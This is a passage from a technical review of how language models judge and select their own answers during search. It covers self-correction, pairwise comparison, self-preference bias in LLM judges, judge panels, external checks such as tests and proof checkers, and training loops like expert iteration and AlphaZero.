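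That is probably too hopeful, because the altered scores were not the model's own wrong guesses, which it presumably finds more plausible. Davidson and colleagues found something like this with weekly song charts, where models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. The 50% also averages over differences between games. If the model always knows the score for half the games and never for the other half, its answers for any one game are either all right or all wrong, so selecting among them gains nothing.

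Davidson and colleagues measure self-judging by subtracting the accuracy of a model's answers from the accuracy of its verdicts, which differs from Song and colleagues' gap, and they didn't test best-of-N. A model that is right 10% of the time and rejects everything it writes has verdicts that are right 90% of the time. It scores 80 points on this measure, but its verdicts are useless for selection. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a model may recognise a correct fact that someone else supplies and still gain nothing from searching its own answers, which seldom contain that fact.

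### Early failures of self-correction

A model can also criticise and rewrite its answer instead of only selecting among several, but early results were poor. In 2023, Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Some earlier successes had used the known correct answer to decide when to stop revising, which amounts to an external check. In 2024, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found that GPT-4's results on planning problems and puzzles got worse when it critiqued its own solutions and improved with a sound external checker.

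A little arithmetic shows why revision is risky for a good model. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and a review repairs a wrong answer with probability $r$ and spoils a right one with probability $h$. Accuracy changes by $(1-p)r - ph$, so the review helps only if

$$\frac{r}{h} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A model that is right 80% of the time becomes more accurate by revising its answers only if it corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If it corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. A model that is right 25% of the time becomes more accurate even if it spoils right answers at twice the rate at which it corrects wrong ones.

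### Comparing answers in pairs

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and researchers have found better ways to ask models for judgements. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models compare two of their own answers at a time instead of scoring each alone.

When a model scores answers one at a time, the scores tend to cluster near the maximum. On one programming problem, the model gave 10 out of 10 to 12 of the 16 candidate programs, although only four of the 16 were correct, and the system chose one that was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared programs directly, it identified the difference in method, and the system chose a correct program. Direct comparison cancels any leniency that applies equally to both answers, but not an error that favours a particular kind of wrong answer.

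Comparing every pair among 16 candidates would take 120 judgements. Singh and colleagues use far fewer, in a procedure that borrows from chess tournaments:

1. Pair the candidates so that each takes part in a minimum number of comparisons. In each comparison, the model rates both answers from 1 to 10.
2. Weight each result by the difference between the ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum for near-ties.
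3. Rank the candidates by their weighted share of wins.
4. Spend the remaining comparisons on candidates with similar ranks, where the order is most uncertain, and return the candidate that finishes first.

If a candidate beats one rival 9 to 3 and loses to another 6 to 7, the win has a weight of 0.67 and the loss has a weight of 0.11. The candidate's weighted share of wins is therefore 0.86, whereas counting the two results equally would give 0.5.

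| Model and benchmark | Scored one at a time | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, CodeContests | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, CodeContests | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-bench Lite | 28.3% | 33.3% |

Gemini wrote eight patches for each of the 300 real software issues in SWE-bench Lite, then judged them from the issue description and the patches alone, without running any code. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of issues. Scoring the patches separately added only two points, while comparing them with each other added seven. On another programming benchmark, pairwise selection raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on hard problems from 40.2% for a single sample to 63.9%.

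The pairwise method used up to three comparisons per candidate, so some of its lead could come from extra computation. When both methods used 64 model calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct still averaged about 45% on programming problems with pairwise comparisons and 33% with separate scoring. But the separate-scoring method used its larger budget to draw 32 candidates instead of 16. It might catch up if it instead scored each of 16 candidates many times, as Zhao and colleagues did with Gemini. Training a model to make pairwise comparisons improved results further.

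### Rewriting answers instead of drawing more

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, returned to self-correction with small open models. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. In each of four rounds, it continues or rewrites every solution, criticises the result and corrects it. A majority vote over the eight final answers then decides. They also ran the procedure without the critiques. On MATH-500, accuracy was:

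| Model | Majority vote, no rewriting | Rewriting without critique | Rewriting with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |

Rewriting alone accounted for 26 of the nearly 29 points the smaller model gained. The critiques added 2.4 points, which is weak evidence that the model can find its own mistakes. The gain may be this large partly because some first attempts stopped short or put the answer in the wrong form. Song and colleagues saw a similar format effect when they trained models on the models' own filtered answers.

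The comparison also uses the same number of solutions for both methods, but not the same amount of computation. Rewriting with critiques takes 104 model calls per problem, while plain majority voting takes eight. Bilal and colleagues report the extra computation but did not test majority voting with the same total amount.

The difference between the two models fits the condition for useful revision. The smaller model was right 26% of the time on a single attempt, so it had few correct answers to spoil. The mathematics model was already right 75% of the time, so its corrections had to be far more careful to improve its accuracy. Individual corrections were noisy for all the models, but the final vote removed some of the damage.

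### Proofs checked in ordinary language

Voting can't be used to choose between proofs, because two correct proofs of a theorem may have hardly a line in common. Self-judgement therefore has more to add when the answer is a proof. For example, Shao and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath-V2, which critiques and rewrites its own proofs, used heavy search to score 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates.

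This is a large improvement on the failures of 2023, but the judge's developers trained it on proofs that human experts had graded, so its verdicts draw on information from outside the search. The Putnam score also combines the generator's skill with the judge's, without showing how much each contributed.

### Whether judges favour their own failures

A model that misreads a question when answering it may misread it again when judging the answer. A stronger claim is that models show *self-preference*, meaning that a judge rates an answer more highly because the answer is its own. Studies published in 2026 differ on how common self-preference is.

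Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even when the criteria were objective. They took programming problems from LiveCodeBench, rewrote each hidden unit test as a yes-or-no criterion, and asked 12 models whether programs met it. For each judge, they divided the false-positive rate on its own programs by the average rate on programs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

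| Judge | Accuracy over all programs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark a failed test as passed when judging its own program as when judging an unrelated model's. A strong model's failures could be subtle enough to fool any judge, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and was zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, too close to 1 to show a preference. On a test of following simple instructions, nearly every judge had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two.

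In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control. They took questions the judge had answered wrongly and asked it to choose between its own wrong answer and a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and asked again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

On MMLU multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance of being the better answer and other models' wrong answers 42%, a self-preference of 23 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 36% and 35%, so it showed almost no self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how judges rated other models' wrong answers removed 89.6% of the measured effect on average. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that judges are mostly uncertain about questions they can't answer,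 whoever wrote the answers. The remaining self-preference was larger in bigger models.

Matching on the same failed question controls for difficulty better than sorting programs into four groups. But Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older models and did not test GPT-5 as a judge, so GPT-5's ratio, the highest in the other study, has not been checked with the stricter control.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference using answers with no writing style. Ten recent models each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then scored their own and one another's sets without knowing which model had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. The average self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for the quality of the sets and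 the severity of the judges, and with two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores left out.

Labeling a set "your own selection" instead of the choice of "another language model" raised its scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points, whether or not the label was true. Asking a model to review an answer in the same conversation where it wrote it may give a similar cue, although Chae and colleagues didn't test that. Choosing story ingredients has no correct answer, so the result may not carry over to mathematics or code.

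Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, come closer to Pombal and colleagues. They had 20 models choose between answers of roughly equal quality and subtracted a baseline for how judges treat answers from third parties. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. The study's weak point is how it matched answers. Two other models scored each answer out of 10, and a pair counted as equal if the answers' average scores were within 0.25 of each other. But the median difference between the two scorers on the same answer was 0.38, so some of the paired answers probably differed in quality.

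The controlled studies make a large, universal self-preference unlikely, but the effect may be real in some strong models, most strikingly GPT-5 on code.

### Why shared errors matter more than average accuracy

A model's bias towards its own answers doesn't necessarily harm search, because the candidates usually all come from that model. If it overrates them all equally, their ranking stays the same, as in game search. Equal overrating does harm only when answers must reach a fixed score to be accepted, because more wrong answers will then reach it.

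The errors that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to uncertainty still damage search. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers over better ones on those MMLU questions, so a search that relied on its choices would have done worse than choosing at random. A mistake has the same effect on the search whether it comes from self-preference, lack of knowledge or a repeated misreading.

A judge's average accuracy can hide a tendency to accept its own wrong answers. Suppose a benchmark pools equal numbers of answers from 12 models, each right 30% of the time. One of these models, acting as judge, accepts 90% of correct answers, 5% of other models' wrong answers and 50% of its own wrong answers. Over the whole pool, 91% of its verdicts are right. But the precision ceiling is 89% when it filters another model's answers and only 44% when it filters its own. A developer who wants to know whether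 a model can search with its own judgement therefore has to measure how often the model accepts its own wrong answers.

Shared errors limit repeated judging, just as they limit averaging in game search. Suppose the evaluator from the opening example, with its 66% ceiling, reads every answer many times and takes the majority verdict. If its errors are independent across readings, the ceiling rises to nearly 100%. But if it always accepts the same fifth of the wrong answers, because it makes the same mistake that produced them, the ceiling rises only to 68%, even when it no longer rejects any correct answers.

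Song and colleagues studied knockout tournaments in which a model repeatedly chose between pairs of its own answers. The gain generally shrank with each round, which they attribute to the remaining answers being more likely to benefit from the judge's errors.

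## Repeated judging, panels of judges and external checks

Asking a judge model about the same answer several times and taking the majority verdict can make its repeated errors more common, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts in three readings out of four will pass almost every vote with enough readings.

### When more verdicts lower the ceiling

Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ verdicts accepts, where $k$ is odd. These rates take the place of $t$ and $f$ in the formula for the precision ceiling. Iyengar proves that $k$ verdicts give a lower ceiling than one verdict exactly when

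$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Voting lowers the ceiling if it multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. An increase in wrong acceptances alone doesn't lower it, because right acceptances may increase by a larger factor.

Suppose, following an example of Iyengar's, that a generator is right 40% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 60% are plausible, and a judge accepts each of these with probability 75% on any one reading. It accepts each of the other wrong answers with probability 5%. The table compares two judges that treat wrong answers this way. The "settled" judge always accepts the same 90% of correct answers and always rejects the other 10%. The "hesitant" judge accepts each correct answer with probability 60% on each reading.

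| Verdicts per answer | Ceiling, settled judge | Ceiling, hesitant judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 46% |
| 3 | 54% | 46% |
| 9 | 51% | 46% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 53% |

Voting raises the share of wrong answers accepted from 47% towards 60% for both judges. It doesn't change the share of correct answers the settled judge accepts, because that judge's verdicts on correct answers never vary. With enough verdicts, the hesitant judge accepts every correct answer, but most of that gain requires more than nine.

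Iyengar tested the condition with eight judge models' verdicts on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, sending each call to one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, taking the majority of nine calls raised acceptances of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by only 2.6%, so the condition held. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority of nine calls cut acceptances of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptances of right answers by 7%, so the condition did not hold.

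The harm on MATH-500 was slight. Those factors pool all the problems. When each problem is measured separately, the ceiling fell on 61% of them, but the average ceiling stayed at about 72%. Success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so eight extra calls per answer did not help. On GPQA, the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%, and success rose by 1.2 points when the system chose among four answers and by 4.8 points when it chose among 64.

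Even where extra judge calls help, they use computation that could have produced more answers. Iyengar counted a judge call and a new answer equally against the budget, and compared fixed rules with the best split of that budget in hindsight. On GPQA, always using one judge call per answer scored 2.6 points below the best split, and always using nine scored 3.8 points below. On MATH-500, the gaps were 0.1 and 1.7 points.

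### Finer scores, repeated readings and separate criteria

A judge that grades from 1 to 5 often gives two answers the same grade even when it leans towards one of them. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, recover that leaning from the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible grade. Instead of taking the most probable grade, they compute the average

$$\text{score} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(g)\,\phi(g)$$

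where $p(g)$ is the probability of grade $g$ and $\phi(g)$ is its numerical value. Suppose the model gives one answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another answer 90% and 10%. An ordinary judge grades both answers 5, but their averages are 4.6 and 4.9.

They also repeat the reading several times and replace the question of whether an attempt is correct with three narrower ones: whether it meets the requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of errors. The final score is the average across all readings and criteria.

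They tested each change on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Accuracy here means how often the judge scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one at the same task.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 grade level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 reading to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From any one criterion to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

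Each test varied one setting, so these gains don't simply add up.

In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful attempt compared the old and new queries on the original database. The failed one compared them on an altered copy, so it never confirmed that the outputs matched. Gemini's written comments mentioned the difference but described it as minor. Over 100 readings, ordinary grades from 1 to 5 favoured the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would have picked the correct attempt 56% of the time. Averaging over the same five grades picked it 69% of the time, and averaging over 20 grades picked it 77%.

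Kwok and colleagues found that additional readings helped less and less, which they attribute to errors that recur on harder examples. Some of the benefit comes from breaking ties. With ordinary grades, 16 readings cut the share of ties from 26.7% to 5.5%, and a single reading with averaged grades was about as accurate as all 16.

The improved judge achieved a modest part of the gain that perfect selection would have produced. When it chose among five GPT-5.5 attempts per task on Terminal-Bench V2, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, a gain of three of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the judge chose among patches from three different models. The chosen patches resolved 78.2% of issues, compared with 76.8% for the best single model and 84.4%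 for perfect selection. The judge averaged 24 scores for each comparison, from eight readings on each of three criteria.

Comparing every pair of candidates soon becomes expensive, so Kwok and colleagues proposed a shorter tournament:

1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, which cancels any preference for a position.
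2. Pick the $k$ candidates with the best results as "pivots".
3. Compare the pivots with one another and every other candidate with each pivot, then return the candidate with the highest average result.

With $k$ pivots, this takes at most $N + k(N-k) + k(k-1)/2$ comparisons for $N$ candidates. For 20 candidates and three pivots, that is 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 190. In a test with 20 attempts per task, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Using three pivots raised this to 66.2% with 4,723 comparisons across the benchmark, and comparing every pair raised it to 67.4% with 13,111. The pairwise method of Singh and colleagues had already reached 64.6% with 1,400, so most of the gain required relatively few comparisons.

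The averaging method needs the model's grade probabilities, which some developers don't release. Kwok and colleagues worked around this for GPT-5.5 by passing its written reasoning to Gemini, which produced the scores. With one reading, these scores were 80.1% accurate on pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own grades. But part of this improvement may come from adding a second judge rather than from finer scores.

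### Weighted panels of weak evaluators

A panel of different models can correct errors that one model repeats, including any preference for its own answers. But if some members are poor evaluators, giving every member an equal vote can lose the benefit of the good ones. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, assembled 33 open reward models and judge models whose success at selecting answers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Their method, Weaver, gives more weight to the more accurate models.

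The weighting extends the earlier odds rule to several evaluators. If their errors are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by that evaluator's $t/f$, and each rejection multiplies them by $(1-t)/(1-f)$. Suppose one good evaluator accepts an answer and two poor ones reject it. The good evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds by 4.5. The poor evaluators each accept 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, so each rejection multiplies the odds by 0.8. Starting from even odds, the answer has a 74% chance of being correct, although most of the panel rejected it.

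These rates are hard to learn without a large set of labelled answers. Weaver infers them from how often the evaluators agree, using labels on about 1% of the data to estimate the overall share of correct answers. Suppose half the answers are correct, and three evaluators are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike. If their errors are independent, the first two agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Only one set of better-than-chance accuracies fits those three agreement rates, so a developer can recover the accuracies without knowing which answers are correct.

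This inference fails when evaluators share errors. Suppose the panel instead contains one evaluator that is right 90% of the time and two identical ones that are right 60% of the time. The identical two always agree with each other, and each agrees with the good evaluator 58% of the time. The same calculation then rates the identical two as perfect and the good evaluator as right only 58% of the time. A large and varied panel makes such an extreme result less likely, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing gains from extra evaluators in their own tests, and they attribute this to biases that evaluators share on hard examples.

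The tests of Weaver used 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The averages cover MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Average accuracy | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Majority vote on final answers | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Best-ranked single reward model | 72.7% | 49.7% |
| Ten top-ranked reward models, equal weights | 69.1% | 41.3% |
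| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% | 81.0% |

If these results carry over to new questions, most of the gap between a model's first answer and its best one comes from poor selection. But the GPQA figure needs independent confirmation. When Iyengar selected answers by the released Weaver scores, accuracy was 86–93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA, below the 46–49% from a single judge call. Iyengar used a slightly older Llama model and a larger set of GPQA questions, which may explain part of the difference. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting separate weights for groups of questions with similar shares of correct answers. Any benefit from this would be hard to reproduce on new questions, because a developer wouldn't know those shares.

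Running the whole panel takes a lot of computation, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues put at 35.35 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) for the 100 answers to one question. They then trained a single evaluator with 400 million parameters to imitate the panel's scores. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation to 1.01 exaFLOPs, a reduction of about 97%. The paper reports a reduction of 99.97%, which probably leaves out the computation used to write the answers, since the paper also says that the small evaluator adds only 0.57% to that amount. They trained the small evaluator on 80% of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so it may do less well on unfamiliar subjects.

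### Checking answers against the web

A judge can also look for evidence. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies questions whose answers are hard to find but fairly easy to check. One question asks for a video game released in 1992 and gives clues about other games in its series, such as which one first had a Chinese dub. Finding the game may mean searching through many series, but checking a suggested game takes one or two searches per clue.

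The same model found answers and checked them, with only its instructions changed. This is self-evaluation, but with access to facts the model may not have learned. On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, the open model GLM-4.5 made an average of 75.3 tool calls to find an answer and 18.0 to check one. On GAIA, an easier set of tasks for AI assistants, it averaged 17.4 and 10.6. Another model, K2, averaged 6.2 calls to find a GAIA answer and almost as many, 5.8, to check one.

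Cheap checking changes how best to spend a budget. Starting from a majority vote over eight GLM-4.5 attempts, which got 35.7% of BrowseComp questions right, Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of using extra tool calls:

| Extra computation | Extra tool calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24 more attempts, then a majority vote | about 560 | 40.8% |
| Checks on the original eight, then a weighted vote | about 100 | 45% |

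The test used only 100 questions, so the four-point difference in final accuracy could be chance. But checking needed less than a fifth as many extra calls as making more attempts. K2 showed the same pattern. Its accuracy rose from about 10% to 18% with 77 calls for checking, and to 15.2% with 370 calls for more attempts. Both models still had room to improve. For GLM-4.5, at least one of 32 attempts was right on 67% of questions.

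How much computation it takes to check an answer depends partly on whether anyone has found an efficient method. For example, one can test a proposed product of two matrices by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results. Repeating this a few times with new vectors makes it very unlikely that an error will go unnoticed. This takes less computation than multiplying the matrices, although Zeng and colleagues give matrix multiplication as a task where checking takes about as much computation as solving.

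Web evidence doesn't settle every question either. A page may be wrong, the model may misread it, or a wrong candidate may fit all the clues the model manages to look up.

### What each external check certifies

Running a program or a proof checker avoids misreadings, because a mechanical rule gives the verdict. But a pass establishes only what the rule covers:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
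|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the accepted axioms | The statement may not express the intended claim |
| Test suite | The program behaves as the tests expect on the cases they run | Other cases, or the tests themselves |
| Matching final answer | The answer agrees with the reference | The reasoning, or the reference |
| Recalculation in code | The code produces the stated number | The code may solve a different problem |

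The first row matters most when a model translates ordinary mathematics into formal language. In Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0 is provable for natural numbers. A translation that doesn't account for this convention may produce a theorem that doesn't mean what it seems to mean.

Such slips limit precision even if the proof checker is perfect. Suppose a model translates 90 of 100 claims correctly, and the search proves 20% of those, or 18. The other ten translations have slips that make the statements easier to prove, and the search proves 60% of them, or six. All 24 proofs are valid, but a quarter of them don't establish the intended claim. More computation helps only if it proves more of the correctly translated statements. To catch such slips, someone who understands the claim has to read the formal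 statement, though this usually takes much less work than checking the whole proof.

OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematical manuscripts, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, illustrates both situations. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, and many come with Lean proofs. For those, a reader has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the one in the manuscript. The reader has to check the whole argument in the rest, and OpenAI warns that these results could contain errors.

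### Tests that reject correct programs

Stroebl and colleagues showed how sparse tests let wrong programs through, but tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

Rejecting correct programs lowers the precision ceiling whenever the tests also accept some wrong ones. The earlier tests, which accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, have a ceiling of 69% when the solve rate is 10%. If they accepted only 40% of correct programs, the ceiling would fall to 47%.

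The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the official fix may pass a test that rejects other correct fixes, so selecting patches with that test can reward memory instead of problem-solving. Flawed tests add uncertainty to experiments that use them as the true reward. Kwok and colleagues' judge improved on an average single attempt by only about two points on SWE-bench Verified, and some of the patches counted as failures may have been correct.

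### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Most mathematics benchmarks compare a solution's final answer with a reference. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by a wrong method. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls such solutions false positives. Its false-positive rate is the share of solutions with a correct final answer whose reasoning is flawed, which differs from the false-positive rate in the ceiling formula.

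In one study, people read solutions from Llama and Qwen models step by step. They counted a solution as flawed if it skipped an essential step, misapplied a rule or added an assumption, made calculation errors that happened to cancel, or misunderstood a concept. They ignored small slips that didn't affect the answer. Flawed solutions appeared with every type of model, benchmark and search method in the study. Neither drawing more samples nor searching step by step with a process reward model reduced the problem. Judge models were not a good substitute for human readers, and even GPT-4o, the strongest one tested, did poorly at finding the flaws.

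Wang and colleagues also found that answer matching distorts coverage more than it distorts the accuracy of a single selected answer. This is because random guessing can produce high coverage when there are many attempts. Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Coverage would therefore be 63% without any reasoning.

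An answer that is correct by luck is good enough for someone who needs only the number, but not for someone who needs a derivation they can trust or reuse. Answer matching also requires a known answer, so it can guide a search only on problems that someone has already solved.

### Running code to help a small judge

External checks can also take over the part of a judgement that a model does badly. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked small Llama models to check calculations with three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-parameter model got much worse as the number of calculations grew, while the 3-billion-parameter model stayed reliable. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of its disadvantage.

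T1 checks solutions in two stages. A small model first writes code based on a solution's reasoning, runs it, and uses the output to accept or reject the solution. A reward model or judge model of the same size then scores the remaining solutions. T1 adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

With 64 solutions per problem on MATH-500, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model did better than a single answer from a model eight times its size. A 1-billion-parameter judge with the code check also beat an 8-billion-parameter judge without it. An ordinary written judgement took about 4,431 tokens per solution, and the code check added only 611, or 14%.

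These gains come partly from sources other than self-evaluation. Kang and colleagues trained the small evaluators on judgements by larger models, and without that training small models struggled to judge solutions. The code check improved results most in algebra, number theory and counting, but worsened them in geometry and on the hardest problems. It can also reject correct solutions, which the second stage cannot restore.

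Kang and colleagues also offer a theorem about why tools help. To check whether $a + b = c$ for numbers below $M$, a model without a tool has to memorise an amount of information that grows at least as fast as $M^3$, while a model with a tool has to memorise none. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, because the proof treats addition as a table of separate facts, although a short rule covers every case.

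The interpreter runs whatever code the model writes, so it can confirm a calculation that answers the wrong question. Suppose a problem asks for the total number of apples when there are 237 and someone brings 321 more. A solution that subtracts gets 84 instead of 558, and code that repeats the mistake will confirm the subtraction. The reward model in the second stage has to detect that the problem called for addition.

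### What an incomplete specification leaves

Combining an external check with a judge works best when they miss different errors. Take the tests with the 69% ceiling and add the evaluator from the opening example, which accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. At the same 10% solve rate, the precision ceilings are:

| Evaluator | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 33% |
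| Tests alone | 69% |
| Both, with independent errors | 91% |
| Both, if the judge accepts every wrong program that the tests miss | 67% |

In the last case, adding the judge makes the result slightly worse than using the tests alone, because the judge rejects a tenth of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones that the tests let through. Its error rates over all wrong programs are the same as in the row above, so the problem appears only when a developer measures the judge on programs that pass the tests.

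Better checking can't recover a requirement that nobody wrote down. Suppose 1% of a generator's wrong programs meet every stated requirement but do something the user would have ruled out if asked. Even a perfect check of the stated requirements accepts all of them, so its false-positive rate is at least 1%. The ceiling is then at most 92% on a task the generator solves 10% of the time, and about 50% on one it solves 1% of the time. To raise the ceiling, the developer has to add the missing requirement or use a generator that violates it less often.

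## Training the model and its evaluator on the results of search

Test-time search leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a system has to repeat the search for every new question. Developers can instead train the generator to imitate the choices that search made, train the evaluator on how those choices turned out, and search again with the improved pair. Small gains and small errors can both build up over many rounds.

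### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named this loop *expert iteration*. The expert is a tree search, which is slow but strong. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move without searching. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position, and the system records how the search divided its visits among the moves.
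3. A new apprentice learns to predict those divisions.
4. The new apprentice guides the next expert's search.

They tested the loop on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The first expert had no learned evaluator. It ran 10,000 simulations per move, finished each one with random moves, and used the rules to determine the winner. After training on this expert's searches, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. When the apprentice guided the search, the combination won 97% of games against the original expert. The network halved the search's speed, but doubling the original expert's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%.

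Apprentices from later rounds, playing without search, comfortably beat earlier experts that used search. The loop can therefore exceed the old evaluator and start the next round from the improved play. How much an apprentice can improve in one round depends on how much better its expert is, so the loop stalls when search no longer improves play.

### AlphaZero's two training targets

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended AlphaGo Zero's training to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero. For each position in a finished game, training reduces

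$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $\pi_a$ is the share of search visits that went to move $a$, and $p_a$ is the probability that the policy gave that move.

The first term corrects the evaluator using the game's result, and the second trains the generator to imitate the search. Suppose the network gives a value of 0.8 to a type of position from which the player wins 60% of games and loses 40%. The average result is 0.2. The average squared error is 1.32 for a prediction of 0.8 and 0.96 for a prediction of 0.2, which is the minimum, so training lowers the value towards 0.2. The network influences which games are played, but not how a finished game is scored.

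Starting from random play, AlphaZero learned enough to go unbeaten in 100 chess games against Stockfish, a world-champion program at the time. But the game result $z$ records who won between two copies of the same program, not who would win with perfect play, so it may not reveal an error that both copies share, as may have happened with KataGo and rings of stones. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won 55% of its games against the previous best, but this test, which AlphaZero dropped, can't expose an error that both networks share either.

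Developers can use game results more efficiently by returning to positions the program misjudged. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a position's "regret" as the squared gap between the search's evaluation and the final result, averaged over the positions from that point to the end of the game. They start some training games from high-regret positions instead of an empty board.

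After 40 more rounds of training with this method, a program that already played Go well on a small 9×9 board raised its win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%. Ordinary AlphaZero training raised it to 70.2%, a change within the margin of error. The average regret of the stored positions also fell, from 0.655 to 0.296 in a separate run, but this is weaker evidence of learning because the method picks positions with unusually large errors, some of which would shrink on a second try by chance. The method also can't find a mistake that no game exposes.

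### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model without an outside result to check its answers. In each update, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 mathematics problems. The most common final answer to a problem became its label. Solutions that matched the label earned a reward of 1 and the others earned 0, and reinforcement learning made the rewarded solutions more likely. The updated model then supplied the solutions and labels for the next batch.

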